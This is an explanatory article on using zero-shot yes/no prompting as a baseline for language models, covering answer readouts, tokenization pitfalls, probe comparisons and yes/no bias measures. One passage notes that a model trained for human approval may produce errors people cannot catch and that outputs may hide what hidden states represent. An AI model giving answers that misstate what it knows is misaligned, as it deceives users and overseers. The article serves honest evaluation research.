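# Zero-shot prompting as a baseline for yes/no questions, and how it fails

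## What zero-shot yes/no answering is and what the baseline is for

Zero-shot yes/no answering means asking a language model a yes/no question directly, without giving it solved examples in the prompt or training it on the task first. The model's answer is whichever of two words, usually "Yes" and "No", it gives the higher probability. The share of questions it gets right this way is its zero-shot baseline. Researchers use this baseline as a plain measure of ability and as the reference point for methods that read an answer from the model's internal activations rather than its output. Activations are the numbers the model computes on the way to that output.

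### From a question to an answer

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. It works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses the example question "Is 22+59=237?", to which the answer is no, since the sum is 81. An experimenter first inserts the question into a prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds every question in a test. The result might be "Question: Is 22+59=237? Answer Yes or No. Answer:". A tokenizer then splits this text into tokens, and different models split it in different places. *LLM-as-Jev* (Li and Wagle, 2026) compares several tokenizers. The Qwen tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so "237" becomes three tokens, while the Phi-4 tokenizer groups up to three digits,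 so "237" becomes one token.

The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model computes a hidden state for each token, which is a long vector of numbers. Hidden states carry information about the text so far, and the model's prediction depends on the last of them. A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to hidden states to output its own answer. It doesn't change the model or use the words the model would have produced.

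To make its prediction, the model takes the last layer's hidden state at the final token and computes one score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their total turns them into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is the next-token distribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "Answer:" the probability of "No" is 0.72, the probability of "Yes" is 0.08, and the other 0.20 is spread over continuations such as "The" or "22". The experimenter compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", which are called the answer words. "No" has the higher probability, so the zero-shot answer is "No", which is correct.

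Researchers usually compare the two answers by their margin, which is the log probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". Here it is log 0.08 − log 0.72, or about −2.2. The sum over the vocabulary cancels in the subtraction, so when each answer word is a single token, the margin is z(Yes) − z(No). The model's answer is "Yes" if the margin is positive and "No" if it is negative. If the experimenter ignores every token except the two answer words, the probability of "Yes" becomes 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.72) = 0.10. This takes one pass through the network, and the model generates no text, so it cannot work through the addition in writing first.

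How well zero-shot answering works depends on the model's training. A base model is trained only to predict text, so it may well follow a question with another question, as on an exam sheet. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow instructions or chat, which makes an answer the likely continuation. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 4 31B, using the same plain prompt on a set of decisions that included yes/no questions. Its score runs up to 100 and combines accuracy with confidence calibration, which is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. The base model scored 64.0 and the instruction-tuned model scored 78.9.

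### Where the practice came from

In 2019 the usual way to get yes/no answers from a model was to train it on thousands of labelled examples. For *BoolQ*, Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) collected 16,000 yes/no questions that people had typed into Google, such as "Has the UK been hit by a hurricane?" Annotators paired each question with a Wikipedia passage that settles it and marked the answer. The questions turned out to be hard, since fewer than 40% could be answered by spotting a paraphrase in the passage. The best system, built on the language model BERT, reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 62% for answering "Yes" every time. It was trained on labelled examples in two rounds, the second using BoolQ's own 9,400 training questions.

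A year later, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested how far a large enough model could get with no such training. The model was GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They distinguished settings by how much help with the task a model receives. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters, typically on thousands of labelled examples. Few-shot prompting leaves the parameters alone and puts solved examples in the prompt, usually 10 to 100 of them; for the sum above, one might be "Is 12+7=19? Yes". Zero-shot prompting supplies an instruction and nothing else. (Some earlier writers had called any use without parameter updates zero-shot, solved examples included.)

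For tasks with two possible answers, Brown and colleagues gave the options meaningful names, "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0, and compared their likelihoods. They warned that zero-shot prompting is sometimes "unfairly hard", because without an example even a person may not know what form the answer should take. The score alone therefore may not show whether a model got the format wrong or lacked the knowledge.

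Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, tried to remove that difficulty through training. Volunteers wrote 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets, and the team trained an 11-billion-parameter model, T0, on part of the collection, holding back four kinds of task entirely. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 held-back datasets at about a sixteenth of the size. Training on more prompts per dataset also raised the median accuracy and narrowed the spread across wordings. The team reported the median and spread over all prompts. Choosing the prompt that scored best on the evaluation questions would have used the answers to those questions, so the result would no longer have been zero-shot.

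The term "zero-shot" has always been somewhat loose. As Sanh and colleagues point out, many web pages list trivia questions with their answers, so a model trained on web text has probably had something close to practice at the task.

### How current models do

BoolQ is still in use, so recent results can be roughly compared with those from 2019. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) ran two open models on BoolQ's 3,270 validation questions and compared "Yes" with "No" in a single pass, as described above. They also tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities and generates no text. Two other studies, by Geuter and colleagues and by Li and Wagle, used samples of about 500 questions and compared the letters or numbers that labelled the two options. *HobbyLM* (2026) gives a zero-shot result for a small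 base model built on an amateur's budget.

| System | BoolQ accuracy | Questions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Yes" | 62% | full set | Clark and colleagues |
| BERT, trained on labelled examples (2019) | 80.4% | full set | Clark and colleagues |
| HobbyLM-1B, base model | 49.8% | full set | *HobbyLM* |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | sample | Li and Wagle |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 82.2% | full set | Deußer and colleagues |
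| Qwen3.8-27B | 87.6% | full set | Deußer and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.0% | sample | Li and Wagle |
| Jev | 91.3% | full set | Deußer and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, written answer | 91.8% | sample | Li and Wagle |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.6% | sample | Geuter and colleagues |

Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, does better when simply asked the question than the best system Clark and colleagues trained in 2019. Li and Wagle tested it both by reading the probabilities and by letting it write its answer, and its accuracy was 88.0% each way.

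The order of the three highest scorers means little, because a sample of 500 leaves an uncertainty of two or three points either way and the studies used different prompts. The labels are also imperfect. Clark and colleagues carefully rechecked 110 of them and confirmed 90%, judging six of the other eleven debatable and five wrong. BoolQ has been public since 2019, and Deußer and colleagues advise caution about results on long-established English benchmarks because the questions may be in models' training data.

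The readout is now available as a product. In October 2026, OpenAI released its Decisions API, a service for questions with a fixed set of possible answers, for general use (OpenAI, *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). In *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, Willison (2026) asked it whether a picture of two pelicans contained any mammals, and it returned a probability of 0.0 with no text.

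### Two uses of the same number

The simpler use of the baseline is to measure what a model can do when asked. A developer who needs a model to check claims against documents wants to know how accurately the model does this with the prompt the product will use. If a clumsy template lowers the score, the score is still correct for that setup, but it understates what the model could do with a better prompt.

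The baseline is also used to test a much stronger claim, that a model's hidden states could represent the right answer even when its output is wrong. Burns and colleagues give reasons to expect this. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to get high ratings from people may produce errors they cannot catch. In *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) class such a gap as a failure of self-expression, as distinct from self-knowledge, a model's ability to recognise what it does and does not know. To look for the gap, Burns and colleagues fitted a probe using contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labelled answers, and compared its accuracy with the zero-shot baseline. Higher accuracy from the probe suggests that the hidden states hold answers the output does not give.

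The argument rests on a subtraction, and the difference has two parts:

probe accuracy − measured baseline = (probe accuracy − best accuracy from asking) + (best accuracy from asking − measured baseline)

Only the first bracket concerns what the model represents but does not output. The second reflects the shortcomings of the experimenter's prompt. Since nobody knows the best accuracy that prompting could reach, any measured gap may be partly due to a poor prompt. A weak baseline therefore makes the model look less able and strengthens the apparent evidence for hidden knowledge.

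Burns and colleagues tested five models on ten datasets. Plain zero-shot answering averaged 62.8% accuracy and the probe 71.2%, a lead of 8.4 points. The models had an answer bias, a tendency to give one of the two answers more often than the questions warrant. When the researchers shifted the threshold so that each answer came up half the time, the baseline rose to 67.2% and the lead fell to 4.0 points, which means that a misplaced threshold had produced more than half of the apparent hidden knowledge.

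Most of the remaining lead came from a single model, T5, which scored 58.8% when prompted and 71.5% with the probe. On the other four models, the probe ranged from 2.2 points below prompting to 5.7 points above it. T5 was trained to fill in words removed from a text, and Sanh and colleagues note that this differs from the format of a prompted task. Much of T5's gap may therefore come from a lack of training in answering questions. On UnifiedQA, a model trained for question answering, the probe led by only 1.7 points.

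A baseline can also be too strong. T0 scored 90.5% with zero-shot prompting, compared with 77.6% for the probe, but its training had covered nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions, so Burns and colleagues left it out of their averages. All these models date from 2021 or earlier, so we can't tell from their results whether a 2026 model has such a gap.

### Why yes/no questions suit the comparison

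When a yes/no test set has equal numbers of each answer, guessing scores 50%, and so does always answering "Yes". The probe and the baseline can then both be compared against 50%, which is why Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in their datasets first. BoolQ as collected is not balanced, so HobbyLM-1B's 49.8% is close to the score from random guessing but twelve points below the score from always answering "Yes". Yes/no answers are also easy to mark, whereas an open question needs someone to decide which wordings count as correct.

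If a yes/no question has a definite answer, exactly one of "Yes" and "No" is correct, so the probabilities that each is correct must add up to one. Burns and colleagues use this constraint to fit their probe without labels. They complete each question once with "Yes" and once with "No", which gives a contrast pair, and fit the probe so that its two probabilities add up to nearly one without both settling at one half.

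The constraint also applies across questions. "Is 22+59=237?" and "Is 22+59 different from 237?" must get opposite answers, so if a model answers both the same way, an experimenter can tell that one answer is wrong without knowing the sum. The zero-shot readout does not enforce this. Rescaling the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" makes them add up to one within a single prompt, whatever the model has learned, but the negated question is a separate prompt with its own probabilities. A model with a strong enough bias toward "No" will give that answer to both.

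## Writing the prompt and reading out the answer

To build a zero-shot baseline, an experimenter turns a dataset into yes/no questions, writes a template, chooses the answer words, computes the margin and decides which margins count as "Yes". The later steps sometimes matter more than the choice of model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-14B on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The model scored 77.2% under one way of reading out its answers and 21.1%, roughly what random guessing gives, under another.

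### Turning a dataset into yes/no questions

Few datasets consist of yes/no questions with equal numbers of each answer, so most need converting. Burns and colleagues converted ten. Where a dataset already had two labels, such as positive and negative film reviews, they only had to phrase the choice as a question. Where it had more, such as news articles sorted into four topics, they paired the correct topic with a randomly chosen wrong one and randomised which the prompt listed first. Accuracy then depends partly on which wrong topics are drawn, because an article about a football club's finances is easier to distinguish from one about world politics than from one about business.

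Another way is to write minimal pairs, two questions that differ by a word or two and have opposite answers. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) assembled about 6,600 yes/no questions, largely of this kind, in *RBCorr*. In one pair, the questions are whether 2 plus 4 equals 6 and whether it equals 4. In another, they are whether an iguana basks in the sun and whether a trolley does. The earlier example, "Is 22+59=237?", would be paired with "Is 22+59=81?" Pairs balance the answers automatically. They also remove a shortcut, because a model that answers "Yes" to anything about basking in the sun gets exactly half of such questions right.

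The same idea works for datasets with open answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. For each problem, it keeps one correct and one incorrect solution written by a language model, and the question is whether a given solution is right. The wrong solutions have to be plausible, or the test measures only whether the model can spot nonsense.

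Balancing the yes and no answers suits the comparison with a probe, but it is less suitable for predicting how well a model will do in use. As Canavan and colleagues point out, most of the code a malware detector scans is harmless, so accuracy on a half-malicious test set is a poor guide to how many of its alarms would be false.

### Writing the template

The simplest template contains only the question. Bhatt and Ivanova tested it alongside a version with a one-line instruction in front and a few-shot version with two solved examples. An instruction such as "Answer Yes or No" specifies which words the model should use. There is little reason to leave it out for an instruction-tuned model, but the case for including it is weaker for base models. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) advise showing the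 possible answers to instruction-tuned models but not to base models, at least on multiple-choice questions whose options change from one question to the next.

Showing the answer format by example is riskier than describing it. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six chat models survey questions with a dummy example that ended "Answer: C". Llama2-70b-Chat then gave "C" the highest probability of the options about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt instead told it to start with a single letter. A yes/no template that shows "Answer: Yes" as its example could have the same effect.

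The end of the template determines which token should come next. Most tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so the natural continuation is " Yes" with a leading space after "Answer:", but "Yes" without one after a line break. A stray space at the end of the template causes a separate error. Burns and colleagues therefore put a space between question and answer for T5 and similar models, and a line break for GPT-J, which predicts text from left to right, unless the template already ended in suitable white space.

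Instruction-tuned models use a chat template, with special markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. The experimenter therefore reads the first token of the reply, which may be "Sure" or "The" rather than an answer. To avoid this, the experimenter can write the opening of the reply, such as "The answer is", and read the token after it. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, call this opening an answer stem.

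They also describe an easily missed fault in their prompt, which quoted a multiple-choice question, including its closing line "Answer with exactly one of: A, B, C, D", and then asked how many readers out of 100 would get it right. Three Qwen3 models began by answering the quoted question, giving an answer letter the highest probability on at least 95% of items. This stopped completely when the researchers deleted the quoted instruction. Putting markers around the quoted question and asking the model not to answer it worked less well. On Qwen3-4B, the permitted numbers still held less than half the probability on 43 of 64 items, compared with two of 64 after an answer stem. Anyone who asks a model "Is this answer correct?" about an exam question can run into the same problem.

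### Choosing the answer words

The answer words should be ones the model is likely to write after the prompt template, and each should preferably be a single token. "Yes" and "No" suit questions, "True" and "False" suit statements, and "positive" and "negative" may work better for a sentiment dataset.

If an answer takes several tokens, comparing first tokens can work only if the two answers begin with different ones. Some of Burns and colleagues' prompts use "choice 1" and "choice 2", which differ only in the digit. Guo and colleagues found a less obvious case in a widely used prompt for rating summaries from 1 to 5. The prompt ends without a space, and adding one before each rating raised the total probability on the ratings from about 0.00001 to 0.99 on Qwen3-4B. But all five ratings then began with the same space token, so their first-token scores were identical. It is safest to tokenize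 each answer as a continuation of the complete prompt and inspect the result. Tokenizing the answers by themselves can mislead, since some tokenizers put a marker in front of any text that stands alone.

For longer answers there are two common scores. One is the probability of the whole string, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The other is the average log probability per token:

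average(y) = (1/n) Σ log p(token i of y | prompt, earlier tokens of y)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer y. The product penalises long answers, because each extra token multiplies it by a number below one. The average can overcorrect for this. Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 0.10 and "Not" a probability of 0.12, and "true" follows "Not" half the time. The product for "Not true" is 0.06, which is lower than the 0.10 for "True". But its average corresponds to 0.24 per token, the square root of 0.06, which is higher than for "True", largely because "true" is easy to guess after "Not".

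*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) found that the better choice varied from test to test. With the largest GPT-3, averaging over tokens raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, where the options are long continuations of a text, but lowered it from 73.5% to 67.0% on a set of easy science questions. On BoolQ both scores gave 62.5%, because "yes" and "no" are one token each and averaging changes nothing. Using single-token answers, or two answers with the same number of tokens, therefore avoids the issue.

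### Computing the margin

Canavan and colleagues compute their zero-shot margin from one token for each answer. But a vocabulary usually contains several versions of each word, with and without a leading space and with and without a capital. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's next-token distribution after a question includes these:

| Version | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| leading space, capital | 0.18 | 0.20 |
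| no space, capital | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| leading space, lower case | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| total | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The answer depends on which versions the experimenter counts:

| Readout | "Yes" | "No" | Margin | "Yes" after renormalising | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one token, with space | 0.18 | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% | No |
| one token, without space | 0.02 | 0.01 | +0.69 | 67% | Yes |
| sum with and without space | 0.20 | 0.21 | −0.05 | 49% | No |
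| sum of all three versions | 0.25 | 0.22 | +0.13 | 53% | Yes |

Summing makes sense because all the versions mean the same thing. The experimenter has to add probabilities rather than their logs, which means exponentiating the log probabilities, adding them and taking the log again (log-sum-exp). Bhatt and Ivanova sum the versions with and without a space, which gives "No" in the example. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, add up variants such as "Yes" and "YES", but only among the ten most probable tokens. In the example, the two rarer versions of "No" could easily fall outside the top ten. The totals would then be 0.25 for "Yes" and 0.20 for "No", and "Yes" would get 56% after renormalising. If no version of either word reaches the top ten, Haller and colleagues record no answer and count the item as wrong.

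Renormalising rescales the two probabilities to add up to one. This never changes which answer is more probable, but it hides how much probability the two answers had before rescaling. The second row of the table has the largest margin and a confident-looking 67%, but the model would produce the tokens behind that figure only 3% of the time. Even the full sum leaves 53% of the probability on other tokens, which reporting only "53% Yes" would not reveal.

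The last step is to choose the answer by the sign of the margin, though some experimenters use another threshold to correct an answer bias. In this example the rules disagree because the model gives the two answers nearly equal probability. In the earlier example, with 0.72 on "No" and 0.08 on "Yes", the remaining 0.20 was too small for any choice of spellings to change the answer. Summing takes little extra work and matters mainly when the probabilities are close. How often that happens depends on the model and the questions, so it is worth running both rules and reporting how often they differ.

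### When other words take the probability

Spelling is one instance of a problem that Holtzman and colleagues named surface form competition. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, so different ways of giving the same answer compete for it. One of their examples asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, with options that include "Whirlpool bath" and "Puddle". A model may give most of its probability to "Bathtub", which is right but not on the list, and then rank "Puddle" above "Whirlpool bath", the correct option. In another example, GPT-3 gave "it was 3:30AM" about one fiftieth of the probability of "it was 3 AM" as the reason a bar closed, though both are equally good explanations.

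Their remedy is to divide an answer's probability by its probability after a short neutral text, such as "because" or "the answer is:". The resulting score, a form of pointwise mutual information, measures how much the question raised the probability of each answer. On most of their datasets it beat both the plain probability and the average. The neutral text and the two answers are the same for every yes/no question, so the method subtracts the same constant from every margin, which is a form of bias correction. On BoolQ it reached only 64.0% accuracy with the largest GPT-3, against 62.2% for always answering "Yes", and it lowered the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version from 58.5% to 53.5%.

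Holtzman and colleagues also tried to show that competition caused the lost accuracy. They took COPA, a test in which a model chooses the more plausible cause or effect, and reversed each item so that the model scored the same sentence after each of two options. This removes competition between strings, because there is only one string to score. If competition had been lowering the accuracy of plain probability, that accuracy should have risen. On the two largest GPT-3 models it fell slightly, from 79.2% to 79.0% and from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed sentences read less naturally, which may have offset a gain, but the experiment doesn't show that competition lowered these models' accuracy much.

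Wiegreffe and colleagues found a way to limit how much competition can matter. They add up the probability of all the listed answers and compare what is left over with the lead of the top answer. Competition cannot have changed the result if

1 − (total probability on the answers) < p(top answer) − p(second answer)

If "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "Puddle" has 0.35, the remaining 0.10 is too small to overturn the lead of 0.20, even if all of it belongs to synonyms of "Puddle". In the invented yes/no example, the lead after summing the spellings is only 0.03 and 0.53 is left over, so continuations such as "It is not" or "Correct" could put either answer ahead.

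Listing the answer options in the prompt is a very effective way to move probability onto them, but it doesn't always improve accuracy. With one solved example in the prompt and the options labelled by letter, all six models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested put nearly all their probability on the options. For two instruction-tuned models, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, accuracy and the probability on the options were almost perfectly positively correlated across prompts. For two base models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, accuracy on MMLU was usually lower when the probability on the options was higher.

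Listing the answer options without the question raised the probability on them from 0% to 67% on average, but changed accuracy by only about six points. Adding the question raised the probability by another three points and accuracy by about twelve. High probability on "Yes" and "No" therefore shows that the model has picked up the format, not that it can answer correctly. An exam-like format may also understate a base model's knowledge, because such formats are rare in its training data.

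### When the reply begins with something else

The first-token readout assumes that the model is about to answer. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing the most probable option at the first token with the option the model chose in its written reply. With an instruction to give only a single letter, the two differed on 51.4% of MMLU questions for Llama2-7b-Chat, 13.2% for Llama2-70b-Chat and 9.0% for Mixtral. On opinion questions, the mismatch for Llama2-7b-Chat reached 66.2%, partly because the model often refused to answer. Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch for five of the six models but did not remove it.

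These are models from 2023, and better training might have been expected to solve the problem. It hasn't done so reliably. Besides the Qwen3-14B result, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) includes a comparison of the two readouts on RedSage-Bench, a test of cybersecurity knowledge:

| Model | Test | Scored by probability | Written answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b-Chat | MMLU | 34.9% | 41.0% | Wang and colleagues |
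| Llama2-70b-Chat | MMLU | 53.9% | 55.6% | Wang and colleagues |
| Mixtral-8x7b | MMLU | 65.9% | 66.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B | MMLU | 21.1% | 77.2% | *Inference for Reasoning Models* |
| Qwen3.6 | RedSage-Bench | 59.2% | 85.9% | *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* |
| Gemma-4 | RedSage-Bench | 86.6% | 45.7% | *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* |

All of these tests are multiple choice, so the gaps may differ in size for yes/no questions. Qwen3-14B's 21.1% came from reading the first token of the reply behind a chat template, and using probabilities was not itself the problem. When the researchers scored probabilities after a plain prompt with five solved examples, the same model reached 75.8%, close to the score for its written answers. The gap between the two readouts was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so a readout that works on one family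 of models needs testing again on the next. Gemma-4 showed the opposite pattern, and an experimenter who trusted only its written answers would have badly underrated it.

Guo and colleagues found this fault in software for estimating a model's confidence, in a setup close to a yes/no baseline. The lm-polygraph library gives a model a question and the model's own answer, prompts it to choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False", and reads the log probability of the word "True". On 500 MMLU questions, the most probable next token was a letter 387 times for Qwen3-4B, 496 times for the 8B model and every time for the 14B model. Many of the letters were C or D, which could only be answers to the exam question quoted in the prompt. "True" and "False" together had a median probability of about one in eight billion or less.

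To see how much the score was worth, the researchers computed its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 means the score carries no information. They compared three readouts, averaged over the three Qwen3 models:

| Readout | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| log probability of "True" | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| "True" against "False", renormalised | 0.660 | 0.860 |
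| "A" against "B" after an answer stem | 0.632 | 0.868 |

The second row is surprising because it uses the same two tiny probabilities as the first. The probability of "True" alone mostly reflects how strongly the model favours some other token, and comparing it with "False" cancels that out. The margin can therefore be informative even when the model is very unlikely to produce either answer word. But in the task of forecasting readers' success, renormalising over the permitted numbers gave 0.493, no better than chance, and adding an answer stem raised it to 0.615.

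Guo and colleagues treat a median below one half on the permitted answers as a warning, and the invented example, at 47%, falls just under that. Before a full run, they also recommend looking at the most probable token overall, letting the model continue writing on some questions, confirming that the answers' first tokens differ in context, inspecting the last characters of the finished prompt, and trying an answer stem. If the stem changes the score, the experimenter should repeat all the checks at the new position. The final test is whether the score tracks correct answers, which requires labelled questions.

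### Letting the model write its answer

Another option is to let the model write a reply and extract the answer from it. This measures what a user would see and works with any interface. Wang and colleagues also found that, for five of six models, written answers changed less than first-token answers when they shuffled the options. *Look at the Text* (2024) extends this to other changes in the prompt and finds that written answers are more robust wherever the two methods disagree.

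*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) instead argues for scoring probabilities, which needs no parser and gives the same result on every run. A rigid parser may miss a correct answer inside a conversational sentence. On replies to opinion questions, simple string matching agreed with human annotators 55% of the time, while a classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on labelled replies agreed 99% of the time, or 96% with only eighty training examples. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, three extraction rules applied to the same written maths solutions gave accuracies of 54.6%, 87.9% and 90.4%. In yes/no replies, a search for the word "no" would misread "There is no doubt that it is", and a search that ignores word boundaries would also match "know".

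Replies without a clear answer need a rule too. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) counts them as wrong, while *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes them. If 80 of 100 replies contain a clear answer and 64 of those are right, accuracy is 64% under the first rule and 80% under the second. Counting them as wrong suits a test of how useful the model is. Excluding them comes closer to measuring knowledge, but it inflates the accuracy of a model that declines to answer hard questions. A comparison with a probe, which always gives an answer, should report the number of replies without a clear answer next to the accuracy.

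### Models that reason first and interfaces that hide probabilities

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the first token of the reply begins the reasoning, not the answer. If the model allows it, the experimenter can switch the reasoning off, as Guo and colleagues did with Qwen3, and read the next token as usual. Otherwise the model has to finish reasoning first. In *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), tight length limits left about 95% of the replies from two reasoning models without a readable answer. Forcing a choice from the probabilities at the cutoff only partly helped. The solution was to let each model finish reasoning, then ask for the answer in a fixed format, with one follow-up question if that failed. This produced usable answers for at least 96% of items on every affected model.

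When the model reasons before answering, its answer may be more accurate, but the margin becomes much less useful for separating close calls from clear ones. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) notes that the model has already written its conclusion by then, so nearly all the probability at the answer position falls on one option.

Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, measured this loss on predictions of whether shoppers would use a coupon or respond to other changes. They read the probability of "YES" against "NO" either directly or after the model had written a short rationale. The direct readout ranked customers better in 12 of 13 comparisons, by 1.5 to 14.5 points of AUROC (one point is 0.01). The gaps were largest for models fine-tuned on customer behaviour. For the untuned model, results ranged from a 2.2-point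 advantage for the rationale to a 3.9-point advantage for the direct readout. A shopper's choice cannot be calculated step by step, so these results are weak evidence about questions on which written steps would help.

Some commercial interfaces don't return the probabilities. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* leaves GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 out of its probability scoring for this reason. Others return some of them, which is often enough. OpenAI's interface returned the 20 most probable tokens for GPT-4o, and according to *MORABLES* (2025) the answer labels were consistently among them. Haller and colleagues used a service that showed only the probability of the generated token, so they submitted each prompt several times, forced a different answer each time, and recorded its probability.

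If an interface shows no probabilities, the experimenter can ask the model to state one. Kraisingkorn and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for a number from 0 to 100. The ranking was slightly better when the number came before the explanation than after it (AUC 0.824 against 0.810). However, the model generates the number as separate text, so it need not match the probability the model gives to "Yes".

*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that token probabilities approximate how often each answer would appear over many identical queries. Repeated sampling measures that frequency more directly. The experimenter asks the same question many times with random sampling on, limits each reply to one token, and counts the answers. Clear cases need only a few queries. In the invented example, "Yes" leads "No" by 53% to 47% among replies that begin with either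 word, but more than half of all replies would begin with some other word. Establishing which answer is ahead would therefore take about 2,000 queries.

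## Measuring a model's bias toward yes or no

A model's accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly, doesn't show whether it favours "Yes" or "No". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test has 100 questions whose correct answer is "Yes" and 100 whose correct answer is "No". A model that answers "Yes" to 60 questions in the first group and 10 in the second gets 60 + 90 = 150 of the 200 right, so its accuracy is 75%. A model that got 75 right in each group would also score 75%, and so would one that answered "Yes" to 95 questions in the first group and 45 in the second.

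### Counting the answers

The simplest measure of answer bias is the yes rate, the share of all questions that the model answers "Yes". In the example, the model answers "Yes" to 70 of 200 questions, or 35%, although half the labels are "Yes".

Reporting accuracy separately for each class of question also helps. Here it is 60% on true-yes questions and 90% on true-no questions. The lower figure is hard to inflate with a bias toward one answer, since a model that always answers "Yes" scores 0% on true-no questions. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, call this lower figure the competence floor.

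Bhatt and Ivanova measure bias by the total variation distance between the labels and the answers:

distance = ½ Σ |G(x) − M(x)|

G(x) is the share of questions with label x, M(x) is the share the model answers with x, and the sum runs over the possible answers. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) shows that with only two answers, the distance reduces to the absolute difference between the two yes shares, which here is |0.50 − 0.35| = 0.15. The distance doesn't show which answer the model favours, so it should appear next to the yes rate.

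The distance can also mislead when the labels are unbalanced. A model that answers 75% of the questions in each class correctly has a distance of zero on a balanced test. If the correct answer is "Yes" for only 20% of the questions, the same model answers "Yes" to 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 35% of them, and the distance rises to 0.15.

### Separating bias from ability

None of these measures shows how well the model could do without its bias. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception under uncertainty, separates the two. Let H be the rate of "Yes" answers to true-yes questions and F the rate of "Yes" answers to true-no questions. Then

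d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is 0.253 and z(0.1) is −1.282. The example therefore has a d' of about 1.53 and a c of about 0.51. Sensitivity, d', measures how well the answers separate the two kinds of question. The criterion, c, measures bias, and is positive when the model leans toward "No" and negative when it leans toward "Yes".

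The formulas assume that each question gives the model some amount of evidence for "Yes", and that the model answers "Yes" when the evidence exceeds c. The evidence follows a normal curve centred on d'/2 for true-yes questions and on −d'/2 for true-no questions, with the same spread for both. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) writes the resulting probabilities as

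P(Yes | true-yes) = Φ(d'/2 − c)

P(Yes | true-no) = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

Here Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the curve back into a proportion. With an unbiased threshold (c = 0) and d' still at 1.53, the model would correctly answer Φ(0.77), or about 78%, of the questions in each class. The bias in the example therefore lowers accuracy by about three percentage points, and the other errors come from limited sensitivity.

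| "Yes" to true-yes / true-no | Accuracy | Yes rate | Lower class accuracy | Distance | d' | c | Accuracy if unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 / 25 | 75% | 50% | 75% | 0 | 1.35 | 0 | 75% |
| 60 / 10 | 75% | 35% | 60% | 0.15 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 78% |
| 95 / 45 | 75% | 70% | 55% | 0.20 | 1.77 | −0.76 | 81% |
| 100 / 100 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0 | −2.58 | 50% |

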